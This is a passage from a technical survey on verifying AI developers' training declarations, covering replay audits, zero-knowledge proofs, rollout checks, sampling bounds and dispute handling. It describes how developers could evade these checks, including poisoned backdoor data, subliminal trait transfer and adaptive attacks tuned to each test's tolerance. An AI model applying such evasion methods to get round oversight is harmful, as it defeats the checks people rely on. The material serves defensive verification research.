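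*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, focuses on data leaving the cluster. The verifier records commitments to all the traffic, then asks the developer to show that a randomly chosen output matches what permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have produced. The more of the output the developer can explain this way, the less room remains to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, such as the weights of a secretly trained model.

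### Proofs that cover every step

For a small model, a developer can prove the entire training run instead of a sample of it. *ZKBoost* (2026), a scheme for models built from decision trees, defines such a proof precisely. The proof shows that the developer knows a dataset matching the public commitment, and that running the stated training algorithm on that dataset produces the committed model. This rules out undeclared data, because the algorithm has no other input, but the committed dataset could still contain harmful data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which describes a similar scheme for neural networks, says that the scheme does not protect against poisoned data.

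The largest demonstrations fall far short of frontier training. Balan and colleagues report that the zkDL system proved each update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second, using batches of 64 examples. At one second per update, proving a run of 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours. The VeriLoRA system handled a model with 13 billion weights, but only for fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, each step took about 250 seconds to prove.

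Akgül and colleagues describe a fine-tuning scheme of the same kind in which each proof covers the choice of batch, the gradient and the change in the optimizer state. Each proof also contains hashes of the model before and after the step, so the developer can join them into a single short proof of the whole run.

A proof that a model is nearly optimal on a dataset shows how well the model performs on that data, but not what other data the developer used. Suppose the lowest loss that any model of a given size could reach on the declared news articles is 2.50, and a developer proves that their model is within 0.05 of it. A model trained on both the articles and exploit code might reach 2.53 on the articles, and the proof would still be valid.

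### Data that the model generates during training

In reinforcement learning, a model answers prompts, a program or a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers, called rollouts, are training data that doesn't exist when the run begins. The rollouts at step 500 depend on the weights at step 500, which depend on all the earlier rollouts.

The developer can commit in advance to the prompts, the starting weights, the scoring program and the random seeds for generating answers. In a fully deterministic system, these inputs determine every rollout. But nobody can compute the rollouts without running the training, so the developer can't publish a Merkle root for them beforehand.

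A running record doesn't need such a list, because the recorder can hash each group of rollouts after the model generates them and before the update that uses them. Liu and Sharma have tested their system only on ordinary training, but they say it works with any self-contained update function. The record should also include the scores, because harmless prompts can still lead to a dangerous model if the scoring program rewards working exploits.

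Recomputing the update would show that the developer trained on the logged rollouts, but not that the model wrote them. A developer could insert a human-written guide to cyberattacks, label it as a rollout and give it a high score. The verifier would also have to check that the model generated the text.

A verifier can check a logged answer by generating it again with the committed seed. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.40, and the seed produces the random number 0.35. Any number up to 0.60 selects "yes", so a log that records "no" is false. However, numerical noise can change which word is selected. If the random number were 0.6001, a chip that computed the probability of "yes" as 0.6002 would choose "yes" instead of "no", and the rest of the answer could then be completely different. The verifier therefore needs either exact reproduction or a rule for near-ties.

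Honest developers may also generate rollouts with a slightly different model from the one they are training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical problems in reinforcement learning, says that generating rollouts takes most of the training time, which encourages developers to use faster, less exact software. It recommends checking whether a shortcut changes the model's choices. A verifier would need to know which shortcuts the developer used, because otherwise legitimate rollouts would look false.

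Some distributed training projects already check rollouts because they receive them from computers they don't control. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a method called grail Proof, which takes the 32 largest internal values the model computes at each token, rounds them and compresses them into a 4-byte fingerprint. Validators use the fingerprints to confirm that a rollout came from the right checkpoint, with some tolerance for differences between chips. These fingerprints alone would show only that the checkpoint had processed the text. A developer could feed the cyberattack guide to the right checkpoint and log genuine fingerprints, so a verifier should also check each token choice against the seed.

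Generating a rollout is the same computation as answering a user, so proofs developed for models in use could also help. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the operator commit to the intermediate results of a computation before an auditor picks parts of it for zero-knowledge proofs, on models with up to 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by revealing only a few committed values along random paths through the network. Its security argument assumes that different models have very different internal values, which may not hold for two checkpoints a few steps apart in the same run.

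When a model learns by acting in a simulated environment, such as a game, the verifier can also check the environment's recorded responses. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a hash-chained log of every action, result and weight update. The verifier restarts the environment from its logged seed, repeats the logged actions and checks that the states and rewards match the log exactly. This exposes invented rewards, but it doesn't establish that the model chose the actions. The check also requires an environment that always responds the same way to the same seed and actions. Live web pages change, so if a model learns by browsing them, the recorder would have to store each page as it arrived.

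Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can score the answers. If a second model does the scoring, the verifier also has to check how the developer trained that model.

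## Checking what the declared data contains without disclosing it

A verifier who is satisfied that a declaration is true still has to judge whether the declared data breaks a rule, such as a ban on working exploits. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task because a developer can honestly declare forbidden data and hope nobody notices it. The verifier can't tell what the records contain from a Merkle root alone, and few developers or governments will hand over the records.

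### Who gets to see the data

Researchers have described four ways to inspect the data, which differ in what each side has to trust:

| Arrangement | The developer must trust | The verifier must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | The verifier, with everything | Little beyond the commitments | Possible now |
| Shared isolated cluster | That nothing but the verdict leaves the cluster | That the cluster runs the tests correctly | 1 to 5 years for partial re-running, as Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 |
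| Confidential computing | The chip and its manufacturer | The chip and its manufacturer | On sale, but probably hackable, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography | The cryptography and a public checking program | About 36 months to a proof of concept, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in 2026 |

Choi and colleagues' method requires the verifier to read the data, weights and settings. A government might be able to demand this access from a domestic company, but a rival government is much less likely to get it. There are precedents for sharing secrets under supervision. Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can also make up for immature technology, so inspectors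 could start work before the other arrangements are ready.

Shavit proposes a shared cluster with no connection to the outside world. An inspection would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the settings, the checkpoints and the training records.
2. The verifier chooses which segments to re-run and which records to examine, having seen only the hashes and some basic statistics.
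3. The developer loads the matching files into the cluster, which hashes them and confirms that they are the committed ones.
4. The cluster runs the verifier's tests and reports only "pass" or "fail".

Baker and colleagues divide control of the cluster between the verifier, who supplies, secures and operates the computers, and the developer, who controls the space around them. The developer blocks stray wires and radio signals, checks people on their way out and limits how much information leaves. Shavit adds that the cluster should have no permanent storage, and suggests building a separate cluster for each type of AI chip so that replays are compatible. A content check is less demanding than a replay because the classifier that reads the records can run on any suitable chip.

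Harack and colleagues describe a similar facility, a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and then monitor. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They list better tests for training data among the research still needed.

A shared cluster lets the verifier keep the tests secret, but the developer then has to worry about what they check for. A rival could learn from a single pass-or-fail answer whether the dataset contains a particular classified report, even though a thousand such answers carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too little to smuggle out a dataset. Harack and colleagues suggest developing "meta-evaluations", which would show that a secret test does what its owner claims.

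If the automated tests are inconclusive, human assessors could examine records inside the facility and send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from a distance. The assessors would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues consider restrictions afterwards, such as a ban on working for any government or major AI company for several years. They also question whether a person examining a very large dataset could learn much that the software had not already found.

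Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, lets each side supply encrypted data that the chip makes available only to a program both sides have reviewed. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But the technology has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions and related security hardware. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that the feature worked on only one Nvidia H100 at a time and that Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. One chip could still run a small classifier on a sample of records, and putting the chip in a jointly monitored building would make physical attacks harder.

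With a zero-knowledge proof, only the developer sees the data. In the system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the developer makes a claim before training, for example that a particular public classifier flags less than 1% of the dataset, and includes a hash of the claim in the commitment. The developer then proves to an auditor that randomly sampled records belong to the committed dataset and that the classifier flags few enough of them to support the claim. But the classifier has to be public, so the developer can run it on the dataset beforehand and reword whatever it flags.

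### How many records to check

The verifier can estimate the share of flagged records from a random sample. Let p be the true share, p̂ the share in a sample of n records, and t the margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger error:

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln(40) / (2t²)

With a margin of one percentage point (t = 0.01), n is about 18,400. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so the same sample size works for a million records or a trillion. A margin of a tenth of a point requires 100 times as many records, about 1.84 million. If the developer claims only that the share is below a limit, the verifier can ignore errors in the other direction. The 40 in the formula then becomes 20, and about 15,000 records are enough for a one-point margin. If the classifier flags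 0.8% of those, the verifier can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 1.8% of the whole dataset.

Sampling also limits disclosure. A developer who refused to open a whole dataset of a billion records might agree to open a sample of 18,400, which is less than 0.002% of it.

How long a zero-knowledge check takes depends largely on the sample size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that an existing system, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving the results of a classifier of the same size on 18,400 records would take 4,600 hours, or about six months on one machine. A smaller classifier or more machines would shorten this. Such a check could therefore be practical well before anyone can prove a whole training run.

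The verifier should sample from the training order rather than from a list of distinct files. If exploits make up 1% of the files but each is ten times as long as the average permitted file, they account for about 9% of the tokens, so sampling files would understate their share. The same would happen if the developer trained on each exploit ten times and on everything else once. Drawing random token positions from the committed order and examining the text around each would give the correct proportions in both cases.

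Rare content is much harder to find. If the classifier flags none of 18,400 sampled records, the verifier can be 95% confident only that it would flag less than about 0.016% of the dataset. In a dataset of a billion records, that could still be about 160,000 records.

A backdoor may need only about 250 documents, as in the poisoning experiments described earlier. If the dataset has a billion records, a random sample of a million has a 22% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to examine about 12 million records.

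The alternative is to scan the entire dataset. As a rule of thumb, running a model on some text takes about a third of the computation needed to train it on that text. A classifier with a hundredth as many weights as the model could therefore scan all the data using about 0.3% of the training computation. A shared cluster might be able to handle this, but the developer would have to bring all the data into it, and a zero-knowledge proof of the full scan would take far too much computation.

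### What a classifier gets wrong

Every bound above concerns the records that the classifier flags, not the records that break the rule. Suppose the classifier catches a share s of the forbidden records and wrongly flags a share f of the permitted ones. If the true forbidden share is p, then:

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the classifier catches 90% of exploits (s) and wrongly flags 1% of clean records (f), it flags 1% of a clean dataset and 1.89% of one that is 1% exploits. An honest developer's clean dataset would therefore already reach a 1% limit on flagged records. The verifier could solve the equation for p, the share of exploits, but only by assuming that s is the same for this developer's data as for the test data. A developer who rewrites the exploits until the classifier catches only 10% of them lowers the flagged share to 1.09%, which is hard to tell from the 1% of a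 clean dataset.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a full scan for rare documents. A classifier that wrongly flags one permitted record in a thousand would flag about a million permitted records in a dataset of a billion. Even if it caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged record in 4,000 would be poisoned.

Baker and colleagues discuss developers who disguise forbidden material, for example by encoding biological sequences as something else. They suggest comparing token frequencies with those in ordinary data of the declared kind, or measuring how well an existing model predicts the records. Text disguised with a simple cipher would probably fail both tests, because ordinary text has very uneven token frequencies and a language model assigns encoded text low probability. An exploit rewritten as a plausible programming tutorial might pass. They also suggest keeping the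 declared material in secure storage, so that a developer who evades today's tests could be caught by better ones later.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale activity, so the proposals would cover a rule on 90% of a leading model's data, for instance, but not necessarily a rule on all of it. As a second line of defence, Harack and colleagues propose testing the finished model for abilities it could have gained only from forbidden data.

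The training code can also give harmless-looking data a different effect. Baker and colleagues describe a developer who hides precomputed weights in the dataset and submits "training" code that copies them into the model. Inspectors might see nothing worse than unusual numbers. To prevent this, the verifier can require every update to have the form

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

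and allow only a short, simple program for u, such as one under 10,000 characters. The verifier also has to confirm that the gradients are correct and examine the loss function. If the developer reversed the sign of the loss, a model trained on safety dialogues would learn to avoid the answers in them.

### Data with an effect that its text does not show

Even a perfect classifier and honest code would not deal with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers prompt a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then have it generate unrelated material, such as continuations of the sequence "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on this material alone, and the student sometimes acquires the trait. When asked for its favourite animal, it may answer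 "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The numbers contain no mention of cats, so a classifier looking for text about cats would correctly flag nothing. An affection for cats is harmless, but a verifier worried about a dangerous trait would likewise have no text to search for.

The effect does not appear in every case. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and they also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) showed it in Gemma-3-4B. These experiments all used fine-tuning, so they do not establish that a small amount of such data would have the same effect in pretraining.

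*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. If that is correct, a verifier needs to know how the developer fine-tuned the model as well as which data they used. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the explanation fits the GPT results.

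### Declaring where synthetic data came from

A declaration that lists only the number sequences would be true but would omit the most important fact. Baker and colleagues propose that developers show where a random sample of their data came from. A developer could give the position of public data in a known dataset, and a supplier could confirm the sale of purchased data. For synthetic data, the developer would provide the program that generated it.

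To cover the cat experiment, the declaration would need several further items:

- a hash of the teacher's weights, with a data declaration for the teacher itself,
- the full prompt, including any hidden instructions,
- the sampling settings and random seeds,
- the program that decided which outputs to keep.

The prompt is essential because it produced the trait, and an inspector who tested the teacher without it might find nothing unusual. The selection program matters because a developer could generate a million ordinary outputs and keep the thousand that best served a hidden purpose.

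With these items, the verifier can regenerate a random sample of the synthetic records inside the shared cluster. If all the records in a sample of 299 match, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the synthetic records have a falsely declared origin. Numerical noise complicates the comparison, as it does for rollouts in reinforcement learning. A match confirms which model and prompt produced the text. The verifier would then have to test that model with that prompt for traits that the student might acquire.

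This is difficult if the teacher belongs to another company. The developer may have bought the teacher's outputs without ever having its weights, so the other company would have to regenerate the sample or provide signed records of the original requests. The teacher may also have learned from the outputs of an older model, which would need its own declaration.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tamper with the data sources. A supplier might secretly work for the developer, or someone might plant a hidden message in a public dataset. Their simplest remedy for planted messages is to accept only public datasets so old that planting data that far in advance would be impractically slow. A sufficiently early cutoff would also exclude most web pages written by AI models, whose source models and prompts nobody recorded. But the developer would lose access to recent text, which would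 probably hurt the model's performance.

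## A complete audit with numbers

Choi and colleagues combine their tests into one protocol. The verifier applies quick tests to the whole run and uses segment replay to resolve doubtful cases. The developer must commit to the dataset before training, and to every checkpoint before the verifier draws any samples.

### The order of the checks

The verifier works through six steps:

1. Compare the last declared checkpoint with the weights of the delivered model.
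2. Hash the dataset to get the seed, and use the seed to work out the data order and the held-out validation set.
3. Generate the starting weights from the seed and compare them with checkpoint 0.
4. Run four quick tests on every segment, and list each segment that fails any of them.
5. Add some randomly chosen segments to the list.
6. Replay every segment on the list and compare the results with the declared checkpoints.

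If the weights in step 1 or step 3 don't match, the verifier rejects the transcript and stops. Two of the quick tests in step 4 are the memorization tests described earlier, which check the data order and put an upper bound, λ, on the share of skipped data. The other two check that the validation loss changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, and that the weights moved about as far as they did in neighbouring segments.

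A failed quick test is normally just a reason to replay the segment, but repeated failures of the order test can be enough to reject the transcript.

The quick tests need four sets of losses per segment. Two are for the declared examples, at the checkpoints before and after the segment. The others are for validation examples and for examples from the whole run, both at the later checkpoint. If each set is 1% the size of the segment, and computing a loss takes a third of the work of a training step on the same example, the cost is:

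4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the training compute

The verifier should use the same validation examples at every checkpoint, so that a change of sample can't cause a jump in the average loss.

### Why the audit needs both quick tests and replay

Suppose the developer skipped half the data in one segment out of 1,000. Twenty random replays would have a 2% chance of including that segment. The quick tests cover every segment, so a high λ would show the verifier which one to replay. The replay would then show whether the developer had skipped data or the model had just memorized it poorly. Choi and colleagues did not replay a segment with missing data. In their experiment with 50% extra data, the replayed weights clearly differed from the declared ones, and they infer from this that a segment with missing data would also fail.

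Replaying randomly chosen segments guards against a false declaration spread evenly over the run. No segment would look unusual in that case, but a replay of almost any segment would reveal the false declaration. The verifier also learns from these replays how far the weights normally move when the developer trains on the declared data alone.

### Auditing a run of 1,000 segments

Suppose the verifier tests 1% of the data in each of 1,000 segments and replays 20 segments at random. The quick tests cost 1.3% of the training compute and the replays cost 2%. If a replay always exposes a false segment, the chances are:

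| False segments | Chance that 20 random replays find one | Replays needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 | 95% of training |
| 10 | 18% | 258 | 26% |
| 100 | 88% | 29 | 2.9% |

If all 20 replays match, the verifier can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the segments are false.

The verifier also replays segments that fail a quick test, which adds to the computation. Four tests on 1,000 segments give 4,000 opportunities for a false alarm. If each test wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest segments, the verifier would have about 20 more segments to replay, which would double the computation needed for replay. Choi and colleagues advise setting the thresholds to suit the replay budget, but leave open how best to do so. Before replaying a flagged segment, the verifier can retest it on a 10% sample, which takes about 13% of the computation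 of a replay.

With five flagged segments, the whole audit would use about 3.8% of the training compute, well above the 1% that Shavit thought developers would readily accept. A verifier limited to 1% of the training compute could test a quarter as many examples and replay six or seven segments, but would detect a lie affecting 100 segments only about half the time.

### Spending the replays where they count

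A verifier with a fixed budget of 20 replays could use some of them on the most suspicious segments. Xia and colleagues give a formula for a sample drawn in two parts. The verifier ranks all m segments by how unusual they look, draws g segments from the top h, and then draws u more from all those not yet chosen. If r segments are false and a of them are in the top group, the chance of picking at least one is:

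P = 1 − [ C(h − a, g) / C(h, g) ] × [ C(m − g − r, u) / C(m − g, u) ]

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 segments are false, and the verifier draws 10 segments from the top 100 and 10 from the rest of the run. If six of the false segments are in the top group, the chance of finding one is 53%, compared with 18% for 20 random picks. If none are, the chance falls to 10%. A real verifier doesn't know a or r, and a developer who can make false segments look ordinary will do so. This is a reason to replay flagged segments in addition to a full set of random ones.

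Shorter segments are a more dependable improvement. If the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000, the verifier can replay 200 short segments for the same 2% of compute. A lie that fills 10 of the original segments now fills 100 short ones, and the chance of finding it rises from 18% to 87%. Shorter segments don't improve the chance of finding a lie confined to a single training step, because the verifier still replays only 2% of the steps.

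Short segments have costs of their own. *OVIG* estimates the total overhead of auditing 5% of a fine-tuning run of a million steps:

| Steps per interval | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.3% |
| 500 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
| 1 | 1,547% |

Most of the increase comes from loading more checkpoints and checking more Merkle proofs. Storage also grows, from 46 gigabytes with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps to about 91 terabytes with one every step, although this run trained only 25 million weights. A full training run of a model with 70 billion weights would need about 840 gigabytes for each checkpoint with its optimizer state in 32-bit numbers, so 1,000 checkpoints would need about 840 terabytes.

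In *SciCheck*, Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by having the developer commit to the checkpoints after each pass through the data. The verifier then draws segments from that pass, and the developer deletes the checkpoints that aren't needed to replay them. In their tests, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of draws is fixed, the developer knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability instead. At 2% per segment, the verifier would still replay 20 on average, and would have an 87% chance of finding a lie that affects 100 segments. The verifier would also have to run the quick tests before the developer deleted anything.

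All these figures depend on a replay exposing every false segment it covers. *SciCheck* contains one case where it didn't. A dishonest developer had stopped training after 35 genuine steps of a 50-step segment. The replay error was 0.58, but the segment passed because the verifier had set the tolerance at 0.65 to allow for noisy hardware. Of the 22 photo classifiers that passed replay with a tenth of their steps invented, however, 21 passed because none of the ten draws landed on an invented segment.

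### False alarms

Honest segments sometimes fail too. If the chance is 0.5% per segment, close to the worst rate that *OVIG* measured when training conditions stayed the same, then across 20 honest replays:

Pr( at least one rejection ) = 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With the 258 replays needed to find 10 false segments reliably, an audit of an honest developer would have a 73% chance of producing at least one mismatch.

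If the verifier treated every mismatch as proof of guilt, penalties would lose much of their deterrent effect. An honest developer would face a 9.5% chance of punishment, and one who had lied about a single segment would face 11.3%. *OVIG* expresses the problem as a condition for honesty to pay:

(detection rate − false-rejection rate) × (reward + penalty) > cost saved by cheating + (1 − detection rate) × other gains from cheating

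In this example the rates differ by 1.8 percentage points. Even if the developer gained nothing else by cheating, the reward and penalty together would have to be about 55 times what it saved.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which they may not be. Three of the honest photo classifiers in *SciCheck* failed replay under a tolerance set from a single reference run. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new reference runs, no honest classifier failed. A badly chosen tolerance can make many honest segments fail at once, so the verifier should calibrate it on several runs.

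### When a replay does not match

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure in a shared cluster where each side runs its own computers:

- The developer can't produce data that matches a commitment. This counts as failing the check outright.
- The replay doesn't reproduce the declared result. The developer may have given false settings or run something else, or there may have been a technical fault.
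- The two sides' computers disagree with each other. The cluster then releases no result, and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

Mismatched replays are the hardest to interpret because a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A developer who can always blame a malfunction has less to fear from an audit, but if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

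Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Both sides should also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that reliably establishes whether an alarm came from error or malice. The paper does not specify the steps, partly because they are a political matter. A reasonable sequence would be to repeat the replay, check the settings, narrow down the segment and only then ask for more access.

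The verifier replays the segment several times, preferably on different machines. If the results differ from one another as much as they differ from the declared checkpoint, the tolerance is too strict for this segment. If the results are close to one another but far from the declared checkpoint, something happened in the original run that the declaration doesn't explain. Repetition can't clear an honest developer whose hardware failed during training, because the failure changed the checkpoint and every replay will differ from it.

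The verifier should check the settings, because an honest developer may have recorded the wrong software version, chip model or batch size, or misreported how the work was divided among chips. The verifier should accept a correction only if a replay with the corrected settings matches. Otherwise the developer could excuse any mismatch as a clerical error.

If the developer kept extra checkpoints from the original run, the verifier can narrow the segment by replaying each half to see which one fails, then dividing that half again. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 steps to one. If training is deterministic, a hash of the weights logged after every step is enough, because the first hash that differs marks the step where the two runs diverged. Retraining the segment with more frequent checkpoints would not locate a random hardware fault, because the fault would probably not happen again.

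The verifier could then widen the disclosure by asking for the hardware error logs, replaying the neighbouring segments or sending inspectors to examine the batch. The difference between the declared and replayed weights may also be a clue to the cause. A flipped bit in a stored weight changes one number, whereas training on a hidden document changes a large share of the weights. This clue isn't conclusive, because a fault earlier in the calculation can also affect many weights, and a developer could disguise a small deliberate edit as a fault.

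Some cases will remain unexplained, but a pattern may emerge over many audits. In 50 audits with 20 replays each, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about five mismatches. If the faults were independent, an honest developer would have 12 or more in about one in 200 such series. The two sides could agree on a limit above which the developer must accept a full replay.

Cankaya proposes limiting faults for another reason: to protect the developer. A malicious verifier could make its own computer fail on purpose and leak one bit of secret information each time, since the other side sees only whether a result came out.

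### Which false declarations each test catches

The table assumes the verifier has every checkpoint. "Sometimes" means the result depends on the size of the lie, its timing or the tolerance. The replay column shows what happens if the verifier picks an affected segment. The last column refers to Liu and Sharma's recorder, which checks 1% of updates during training.

| False declaration | Seed and starting weights | Memorization tests | Weight distance and validation loss | Replay | Recorder |
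|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data added to one segment (5% or more) | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Caught | Sometimes |
| Data added to every segment (5% or more) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A few hundred documents added | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Data skipped (5% or more of a segment) | Missed | Caught | Sometimes | Caught | Sometimes |
| Equal amounts swapped (5% or more of a segment) | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Sometimes |
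| Equal amounts swapped (0.5% of a segment) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Invented checkpoints | Missed | Caught | Sometimes | Caught | Caught |
| Two runs joined together | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Sometimes |
| Trained model declared as a random start | Caught | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Missed |
| Second dataset fitted to the run afterwards | Caught | Untested | Missed | Sometimes | Caught |
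| Small direct edit to the weights | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Several of these entries are inferences from how the tests work, and "caught" refers to fairly simple versions of each lie. The recorder can easily miss a joined run, because a developer who swaps in another model's weights falsifies only one update, which a 1% check would miss 99 times out of 100. The saved checkpoints would still show the jump, so the other tests are still needed alongside the recorder.

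### Why passing several tests is not proof multiplied

Suppose three tests miss a careless liar 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which would suggest that the three tests together catch almost everyone. The calculation is valid only if the misses are independent. In general:

Pr( pass A, B and C ) = Pr( pass A ) × Pr( pass B, given a pass on A ) × Pr( pass C, given a pass on A and B )

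A developer who knows the tests will choose a false declaration that passes all three. For example, swapping 0.5% of a late segment for undeclared data leaves the weight distance normal and changes λ too little to notice. The verifier would learn almost nothing more if the run also passed the order and validation-loss tests, because the swap is too small for those to detect either. The only remaining check is a random replay, which has a 2% chance of including the segment, and even then the swap may fall within the tolerance.

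The adaptive attack in *OVIG* gives this a numerical form. The attacker adds a forbidden gradient to the normal one and makes it as strong as each check allows. On the language model, the permitted strengths were roughly:

| Check | Permitted strength |
|---|---|
| Memorization test | 1 |
| Comparison with honest copies | 0.1 |
| Weight distance, every step | 0.0001 |
| Gradient comparison, every step | 0.000001 |

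The researchers tested each check separately. An attacker who faced all four would presumably use the lowest of these strengths, so the four checks together would be about as strict as the gradient comparison alone.

A developer who knows the quick tests can also rehearse by running them on a false transcript with thousands of different random samples, and submit the transcript only if it nearly always passes. Cankaya notes that an attacker could likewise practise on a replica of the verification equipment. A miss rate measured on false transcripts that nobody had refined this way will be too low.

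The chances that each check misses a falsification multiply when the checks come from separate random draws that the developer can't predict or influence. Each additional replay therefore lowers the chance of escape, and so does adding a different kind of check. If a developer falsifies 100 updates within one segment, the recorder misses them all 37% of the time, and 20 random replays miss the segment 98% of the time. Both miss with a probability of about 36%, provided that each check detects the falsification whenever it samples an affected update or segment.

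Each extra test also adds false alarms. On the photo classifier in *SciCheck*, replay alone had an F1 score of 0.922. Adding the statistical check lowered it to 0.906, because that check rejected some honest runs and caught only one dishonest run that replay had missed.
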